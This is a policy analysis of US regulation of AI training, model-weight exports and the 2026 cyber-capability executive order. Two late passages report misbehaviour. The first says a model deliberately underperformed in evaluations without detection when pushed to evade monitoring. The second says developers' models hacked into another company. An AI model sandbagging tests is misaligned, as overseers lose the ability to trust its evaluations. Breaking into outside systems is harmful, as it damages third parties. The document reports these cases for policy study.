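After a company's notification, BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. A company that stopped doing work of this size would still have to confirm that every quarter for nearly two years.

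The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter for national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models and that it had to know what American companies were building. The proposal did not let BIS order a company to change a model, delay its release or stop training.

| | Training reports (January) | Special measures (January) | Quarterly notices (September) |
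|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | American cloud providers | American developers and owners of large clusters |
| Whose activity matters | Foreign customers | Foreign customers and resellers, or everyone in a country | The company's own |
| What triggers it | Technical conditions still to be published | Malicious cyber activity | A run above 10^26 operations or a very large cluster |
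| What can follow | Further questions | Conditions or a closed account | Further questions |

Together, the two proposals would have given BIS information about most very large training runs involving an American company, but much less power over the models. The September rule was better suited to judging danger because the developer, unlike the cloud provider, holds the test results.

BIS had already conducted one mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The September rule would have made the survey recurring. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year.

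ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, objected to the compute thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It argued that a smaller model with better performance could be more dangerous than a larger one, and wanted performance to trigger the reports. ITIF is right about smaller models, but BIS wanted six months' notice, before there would be any performance to measure. The proposal also used compute only to decide whom to question, and the questions included test results. A performance trigger would work better as an addition to the compute thresholds, to cover models that turn out to be dangerous despite their small size.

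### Allies, and the choice of training as the target

The January rule attracted far more attention. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counted 522 submissions. Large companies were fairly welcoming at first. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes rule aimed at protecting cloud services from foreign cyber threats* reported that Microsoft supported identity checks for providers of AI infrastructure, while IBM supported the aim but wanted more consultation. BIS never answered the 2024 comments in a final rule, so replies to them have to come from other analysts or from the proposal itself.

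Two CSET researchers, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), wanted BIS to go ahead with identity checks but hold back the AI reports until allied governments had adopted matching rules. Allies would dislike having details of their companies' models sent to the US government, and foreign developers could avoid the reports by renting from a provider outside the United States. Three months earlier, CSET had itself proposed notification by providers as a first step. The new advice kept that idea but delayed it until allies agreed, which could take years.

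Allison and Triolo cite a group of French AI experts who told President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Some Europeans also remembered the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that makes it easier for American courts to obtain data held abroad.

Allison and Triolo reply that the reports would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models. Most of the important developers in friendly democracies had already promised to share information about training with the US government. This answers the charge of mass surveillance well if BIS set the threshold high, but it does less to address the fear that customers would leave. A company about to spend $100 million or more on computing has good reason to compare providers, and if even a few such customers left, BIS would receive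 few reports.

Allison and Triolo preferred a system in which developers would report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. Cloud providers would confirm only that a developer had filed its notice. They also raised a legal doubt about both executive orders, which relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Critics had warned that using the act too freely might provoke a court challenge that also weakened the sanctions.

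Feldgoise and Dohmen's second, more fundamental objection was that BIS had explained why it wanted to identify hackers, but not why it wanted to monitor training in particular. The harm depends largely on what people do with a finished model, and a criminal does not need to train one. Cybercriminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta gives away. The January rule would not have required anyone to report a foreign gang for running a downloaded copy on rented chips.

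The proposal does not really answer this. The best defence is that a cloud provider can see a large training run on a customer's bill, but mostly cannot see the use of a small downloaded model that way. Feldgoise and Dohmen recognised the difficulty, since they recommended monitoring deployment only if it was technically feasible. Reports on training would have given the government some warning of what foreign developers were building, but would have done little to catch the hackers BIS cited to justify them.

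### Too many reports, and too little in them

Nearly every recent language model can write computer code, and Feldgoise and Dohmen thought this ability alone would make a model "potentially capable" of malicious cyber activity. The law firm Wilson Sonsini similarly warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that a broad definition could require reports on almost every foreign party that trained a model.

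Much would have depended on the missing threshold. At the price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million and one of 10^24 operations about $1.25 million, which many more companies can afford. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a low threshold would flag more models than officials could review. The penalties would have made over-reporting worse. A provider that deliberately failed to report risked a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and its staff up to 20 years in prison, while an unnecessary but honest report carried no penalty. Cautious lawyers would therefore have told providers to report whenever in doubt.

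BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, asked BIS to drop the criminal penalties and use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. It admitted that the threshold was imperfect, but said providers could at least estimate a customer's compute, while they could not tell whether a customer's model would be good at deceiving people or spreading misinformation.

BSA also pointed out that providers lacked much of the information BIS wanted. They cannot see how a customer protects its weights or whether someone has stolen them, and their contracts often forbid them to look. They would have had to ask the customer and pass on the answer, and a hostile developer could have lied.

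The Stored Communications Act might have prevented even that, because it restricts what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers. BSA read the Act as requiring officials to get a subpoena for names and payment details, a court order for most other records and a warrant for the content of communications. The proposed reports involved none of these. The Act has exceptions, including one for consent, but BSA thought none applied. Providers could perhaps have written consent into their contracts for very large jobs, but that might have driven those customers abroad.

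BSA proposed that foreign customers report to the US government themselves, and that providers check only that they had done so. This would avoid most of the legal problem and direct the questions to the customers, who know the answers. Providers could still check those answers against the customers' bills.

BSA objected to the cost, arguing that a provider would have to investigate all its customers, including who owned them, to find out which were foreign, while its foreign competitors would not. SIIA (2024), the trade group that had also criticised the 2023 rule, warned that the proposal could damage American policy on privacy and international data transfers, and even national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF shared the government's goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective.

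The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between about $270,000 and $172 million a year in total. The lower count covers a core group of 25 cloud providers. The ranges are so wide because the upper count adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census figures, although BIS acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud computing. The upper count is therefore a ceiling and a poor guide to how many firms would have had to comply.

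BIS may have underestimated the work for the largest firms. It assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take about 20 minutes. A thousand looks low for a company that sells computing power worldwide. BIS also allowed an average of 20 minutes for a report on a training run. That would be enough time to copy details from a bill, but hardly enough to question a customer about four years of security breaches.

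### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

Allison and Triolo expected complaints from industry and allies to change some details of the January rule but not to stop it. They reported that officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but officials missed that date. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to federal law.

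The revocation removed the instruction behind the AI training reports and the September rule. It did not itself cancel either proposal, and the Defense Production Act still allowed the government to survey industry, but nobody in the new administration was under orders to finish them. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the January rule as proposed and not enacted. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of either rule, or a notice withdrawing it, by late 2026, so both are best regarded as dormant.

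The identity checks and special measures had a separate legal basis in Trump's 2021 order, so Executive Order 14148 could revoke Biden's order without changing the 2021 one. The 2021 order built on a national emergency over cyberattacks first declared in 2015. A 2025 presidential message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still listed the 2021 order among the amendments to that emergency. In June 2025, Trump amended the 2015 order but left it in force, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*.

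BIS could therefore probably have completed the part of the rule aimed at hackers without the part on AI, but the identity checks did not go ahead either. BSA had advised BIS to handle the two orders in separate rules, which in hindsight was good advice for anyone who wanted the checks to survive a change of president.

In November 2026, BIS returned to regulating rented computing, this time through chip licences. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip exporters must now keep records of the customer checks made by the foreign data centers they supply. The test is where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. This revives part of the 2024 proposal for data centers abroad, but not the reports on what a foreign customer is training.

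## The 2025 export rule on model weights and the guidance that followed

The 2024 proposals would have required reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on large training runs, but would not have let BIS control where the finished models went. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any other country, and was the first American rule to base an export licence requirement on a feature of the model itself. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

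BIS concentrated on weights because the rest of a model is easier to obtain. Developers often publish their designs and code, or competitors can work them out, but nobody can produce the weights of a very large model without thousands of advanced chips. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards more easily than someone who only uses a chatbot. Theft of the weights is also irreversible, and BIS gave the hypothetical example of a terrorist group that obtains a single copy and keeps the model's full abilities permanently.

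### The threshold for closed weights

The rule added a new category to the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS saw no point in controlling smaller models, because companies already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation, at 10^26 operations and above, to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

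According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the definition yet but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The control was a precaution, so it imposed little burden at first. BIS also had to predict which models would be dangerous before anyone could test them.

The counting rules were more careful than in the earlier proposals. For a simple model with N weights, BIS worked out that each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to process and another 4N to adjust the weights, so training on D pieces takes

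C = 6 × N × D.

A model with 10^12 weights would reach the threshold after training on about 1.7 × 10^13 pieces of data. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total.

BIS also addressed a way around the threshold. A developer can train a small model on material written by a larger one, giving it some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. Under the rule, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, its training operations counted too. For example, if a company had used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model mostly on text from its own closed model of 8 × 10^25, the new model would have counted as at least 1.2 × 10^26 and needed a licence, although neither model reached the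 threshold alone.

### Open weights and the moving floor

The rule left out every model whose weights the developer had published. Export law generally does not control published technology, and BIS also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. Open weights let small research groups study safety and small companies build products, such as translation software for particular languages.

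If a company trained an open model further and kept the result closed, the new model stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a reference figure, whichever was higher.

The reference figure appears to be the rule's moving lower threshold for licensing. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was available for free. A closed model therefore needed no licence if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model on common benchmarks. Exporters could apply this test themselves, using guidance from BIS or opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

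Suppose a company publishes a very strong model, and officials estimate that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then need no licence. The floor could rise but not fall, because BIS did not want better algorithms to bring exempt models back under control. If researchers later published a way to match the model with half the computing, the floor would stay at 3 × 10^26.

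This was a sensible way to stop a fixed threshold from catching more and more ordinary models. But the test compared the operations used in training rather than the models' abilities. BIS itself observed that closed developers have private methods that get more out of the same amount of computing. If those methods are twice as efficient as the published ones, the closed model in the example would match one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations using published methods, so it would be better than the open model and still be exempt.

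The floor also made the reach of an American control depend partly on who released the best open model, which could be a developer in China. The exemption for publishing meant that an American developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in Warsaw, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS answered that open models were behind closed ones and that it would keep watching them, but this answer held only as long as open models stayed behind.

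### Where the recipient had its headquarters

Whether the rule applied to a model depended on the model's size. If it applied, the outcome depended mostly on where the recipient was headquartered. BIS listed the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive weights without applying for a licence, even at a data center elsewhere, if that data center was outside Macau and the D:5 countries and met strict security rules.

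| Recipient | Where it would keep the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British company | Britain or India | No licence application if storage is secure |
| British company | China | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Indian company | India or Britain | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company | Anywhere | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

A presumption of denial means BIS expects to refuse an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. For weights, BIS applied the same presumption to companies from India, Poland and China, although it treated these countries very differently for chips. It explained that because weights are so easy to copy, even one diversion could do extreme damage, and every doubtful application therefore needed close scrutiny.

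The security rules required the recipient to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the recipient had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. An outside assessor had to certify the data center's wider security every year. These security requirements would have applied from January 2026.

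The control also applied to weights that foreign developers trained in their own countries, if they used advanced chips subject to American export law. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian partner.

The licence requirement did not apply to permanent employees of companies from the listed places, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work on its model without triggering a deemed export. BIS also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an application or a programming interface, so people in India or China could keep sending questions to a model whose weights stayed in Virginia.

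### What a cloud provider had to ask

Under the rule, an export took place when the weights left the United States. Renting out chips in the country did not count as an export, even if the customer was foreign. If the model was trained abroad, moving the weights to a third country or transferring them to a new user within the same country could also require a licence.

BIS was most concerned about the handover of a model to the customer after training. It gave the example of an American cloud provider that trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The provider hands over the weights inside the United States, and the subsidiary can send them to its parent in seconds. BIS warned that if the subsidiary did so, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

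It therefore added a new warning sign, Red Flag 28, to its guidance for exporters. The flag applied when a provider helped to train a model in the 4E091 category for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed places. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the provider then had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

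A provider could reasonably handle these questions. It already knew roughly how much computing the customer had bought, and it could check where the customer's parent company was based. Unlike under the January 2024 proposal, it did not have to judge whether the model would be good at hacking. But it had to rely on the customer's answer about its plans, and a company that intended to smuggle its weights abroad would be unlikely to admit it. The provider also could not track the weights once the customer had them.

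A foreign customer did not necessarily have to move its model's weights to its own country. An Indian company could in principle have trained a large model in Virginia, kept it there and served Indian users over the internet. It would still have had to be careful about which foreign employees in the United States had access to the weights.

BIS was stricter with data centers abroad, because it could attach conditions to their chips. A company in a listed country that received chips under the new licence exception had to promise not to rent them to companies based outside the list for training 4E091 models, unless BIS agreed. Data centers that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users" faced the same restriction, and they also could not train such models themselves at sites outside the listed countries. They could still fine-tune such a model, using up to 25% of the operations used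 in its original training, and could rent out chips for running models. For example, an Indian company could rent an approved data center's chips to use a model, but not to train a very large one from scratch.

### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, asked for a thorough rethink of the rule. It complained that the outgoing administration had not formally consulted the industry and doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce something so complicated.

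The association's comments were about chips, not weights. Each country outside the listed places and the D:5 countries would get a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. The quota would be the same for India as for Luxembourg. One large cloud company could use up a country's entire quota, and companies would have an incentive to apply early and ask for more than they needed. The association saw no reason why NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia were not on the list of partners. It expected customers in such countries to turn to non-US suppliers, even ones with worse technology.

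BIS had written that its controls would "address only the starkest risks". The association called this incorrect, because the rule also covered older chips already common in gaming, education and agriculture. BIS's description was fair for weights, since the control affected no model that BIS knew of, but much less convincing for chips.

BIS never replied to the comments, because it abandoned the rule first, but parts of the rule partly address them. A company outside the D:5 countries could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, though some paperwork was still required. A government that gave security assurances could have its country's quota doubled, and approved data centers had separate, larger allowances. A quota of 50,000 H100s was also large enough that a single cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

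The objection about foreign suppliers applies to weights too. A Polish bank that could not obtain an American model's weights might download a Chinese open model instead. But an American cloud company could have kept the weights in its own data center in Warsaw and served the bank from there, which would have been good enough for many customers. This arrangement would also have made them more dependent on a few large American companies, and the association already worried that the rule would create a global oligopoly in cloud computing.

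### May 2025: from size to purpose

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Reed Smith (2025) reports that the instruction not to enforce it came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* summarises the press release, in which BIS cited unnecessary burdens on industry and tensions with countries that the rule had relegated to a "second tier". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where American companies were looking for AI deals.

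BIS promised a replacement and issued three guidance documents the same day. One listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China, and another warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The third, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), covered AI model training. It relied on existing "catch-all" controls, under which an ordinary transaction needs a licence if the parties know it will serve a prohibited purpose.

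The statement covered the shipments to foreign cloud providers described at the beginning. It also said that an American person or company might need a licence to provide any support or service that could help train a model for a company from Macau, China or another D:5 country, but only if the American knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This appears to include a cloud provider that rents out its own chips and exports nothing. In 2023 the controls on U.S. persons had not covered AI training as such, but BIS was now applying them to training for these purposes. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training, even if they had broken no rule.

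| | January 2025 rule on weights | May 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What could need a licence | Sending closed weights to another country | Supplying chips or services for training |
| Size of the model | At least 10^26 operations and above the moving floor | Any |
| Headquarters of concern | Anywhere outside the 19 listed places | China, other D:5 countries and Macau |
| Purpose of the model | Irrelevant | Weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |

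Three hypothetical customers of an American cloud provider illustrate the difference between the January rule and the May guidance. The first, an Indian company, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations to advise farmers. The January rule would probably have barred it from taking the weights home, but the May guidance does not affect it. The second, a Chinese intelligence contractor, trains a model with 10^24 operations to sort satellite pictures. The January control on weights did not cover a model that small, but under the guidance the provider may need a licence if it knows the model's purpose. The third, a Chinese company, trains a commercial chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations. The January rule would have made it very hard to export the weights, but the guidance requires nothing unless the provider knows of a prohibited use.

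The new test handles the first two cases better, because a small model can be dangerous if the wrong people have it, and Indian farmers are not a threat to the United States. But the test depends on the model's purpose, which a cloud provider normally cannot see. The customer may not know the purpose either, since an army can adopt a commercial chatbot years after it was trained.

BIS tried to make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. WilmerHale explains that the guidance gives companies "knowledge" in the legal sense, because a company told about the warning signs cannot easily claim to have missed them. One sign was a cloud provider that could not confirm that its customers were headquartered outside China. BIS also advised exporters to check whether a data center could power the chips it had ordered if those chips needed more than 10 megawatts. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion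 Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* similarly concludes that the documents raised the standard of care, although they were not regulations.

The guidance probably made careful companies more careful. It did less to stop customers with a plausible cover story, and it largely left alone ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's article in National Law Review, faults BIS for discarding a working rule before it had a replacement. Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips abroad, a gap BIS had asked about in 2023.

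The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months without being enforced. BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission also removed the control on closed weights. The government had already used export law in another way in June 2026, when it issued an order against two named models.

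## The June 2026 executive order: a classified test and chosen early users

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against the two Anthropic models, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which singles out models by testing their cybersecurity abilities. Earlier American rules had singled out models by their training compute, by where the companies involved were headquartered or, in the May 2025 guidance, by what the customer wanted the model for. The new order does not mention training compute and gives cloud providers no role. Instead, the government deals directly with the developer and helps choose which organisations use the finished model first.

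### From Mythos Preview to the order

The order grew out of the government's reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected institutions so they could prepare for a general release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

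Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect the US government's most sensitive networks. TokenFeed's *White House keeps Anthropic's vulnerability hunter on a short leash* reports that the White House declined Anthropic's request to add about 70 companies, partly because it worried that the government would get less use of the model. Anthropic later widened access to about 200 organisations. If the report is right, the White House influenced who could use the model before any order gave it a role in choosing.

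By early May, officials were considering a much broader policy that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted a milder system in which the government would see models first but could not block them, and the final order is close to that.

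Officials and companies also disagreed about how long the government's preview should last. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. He told journalists that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The version he signed in June allowed up to 30 days.

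OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, and released their successor, GPT-6 Astra, 69 days later. Under the May draft's 90-day review, the government could still have been examining the GPT-5.6 models when GPT-6 Astra was ready.

### What the order sets up

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They had to consult White House officials and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies also had to set the score, or some other threshold, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

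The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge, when one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST. The obvious advantage is that the NSA employs people who know how to break into well-defended networks. But the NSA also uses Mythos itself, as Defense One (2026) reports, so it has its own interest in early access to such models.

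The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
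3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from release to the partners, not to the public. If a developer gives the government a model on September 1 and the government uses the whole period, the partners get the model on October 1. The order does not specify how long their head start lasts, so the developer could in principle release the model to everyone on October 2, leaving a bank or a hospital almost no time to repair anything.

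Other parts of the order are meant to help these defenders. CISA must make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Together, these measures resemble the system of coordinators and defenders that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, although their scenario gave the defenders a full year.

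The order does not require a covered model to pass any test. It does not require developers to add safeguards after a bad result, and it sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

That clause limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. A later provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic before the middle of the month.

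### Measuring ability instead of size

A capability test avoids ITIF's objection to compute thresholds because it would cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers and exclude a very large translation model. The developer's nationality doesn't affect the result either, so a model from the British laboratory in CSET's example would get the same one as a Chinese model with the same capabilities.

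The test also has drawbacks that a compute threshold does not. A developer cannot know before a training run how the model will score on a secret test, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the benchmarks may never become public. There are decent reasons to keep the questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model on them and hostile governments could learn what the NSA worries about. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible.

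The order relies on developers to come forward, and no cloud provider has to report a large training run, so it doesn't help officials notice a model in the first place. This may be enough for the few closely watched American companies. It would do nothing about a foreign developer that quietly rents American chips, the case the January 2024 proposal was written to address.

The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model is also good at hacking. A model may also not show everything it can do during the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, so the result is more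 a reason not to rely on a single score than evidence that Astra cheats on tests.

### How developers already sorted their users

The idea of trusted partners came from the developers. Anthropic's method with Mythos Preview was to keep the whole model from everyone except chosen organisations. OpenAI used a more gradual one for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program had three levels, which Claw Times describes:

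| Version | Who could use it | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Ordinary tasks, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | People doing verified defensive work | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Simulated attacks and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable |

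OpenAI assesses end users by a different criterion from the one in export law. It gives less weight to where a company is headquartered than to whether the company's staff defend networks professionally.

This kind of sorting suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A tester who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may have to write a working attack, and a criminal would ask for the same thing. A developer that refuses all such requests loses useful customers. Checking who is asking is a reasonable way to serve those customers without helping criminals, as long as the check works and nobody steals a trusted user's account.

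### GPT-5.6 and the first government-approved users

The government began to influence releases before its framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It added that this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders.

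Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A developer that shares a list can still add a company the government dislikes.

Other reports suggest that the government did more than advise. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without approval. On July 8, twelve days after the limited preview began, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Although the delay was short, a company that waits for a green light is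 asking for permission, even if the order describes the process differently.

Later in July, CNBC reported that the government would take over the choice of partners, a claim relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program, through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

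The order's text supports the official. It calls for developers and the government to "collaborate" on choosing partners, and it describes a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The treatment of GPT-5.6, however, gives more support to CNBC's sources.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, but would not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials presented it to selected companies on August 4. The invited companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on that day's meetings and spoke to journalists.

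Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. A covered model is a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, and companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

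Asking for nearly finished models partly solves the problem of models that become dangerous only in their last round of training, but it also means that the government sees nothing until late in development. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases of its own, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A review that starts 30 days before trusted partners get the model cannot prevent an accident in a developer's own tests months earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that the framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

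The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Like the similar exemption in the 2025 rule on weights, this makes sense only while open models are less capable than closed ones. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which The Next Web says matched or beat GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 was equally good at hacking, but David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, saw the model as a reason to worry that the United States was slowing itself down with rules that other countries would ignore.

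Even the companies at the August meeting may not know the details. Axios reported in September that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. By late 2026, the government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model or published a list of participating developers, and developers that attended a briefing were not necessarily taking part.

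### Astra and the developers' own limits

The best-documented delay after August was OpenAI's own decision. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It slowed development to add testing and security. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "voluntarily informed the administration".

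By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Only a small group of "alpha testers" received its full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, but that OpenAI would not name the organisations. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in a Daybreak program, and paying customers were due to get access within days.

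| Model | First users | Who limited access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic, with reported White House opposition to adding 70 more | Anthropic widened access to about 200 |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government clearance for a broad launch after 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Daybreak organisations | OpenAI, under its own safety policy | Wider release, with the strongest cyber abilities still restricted |

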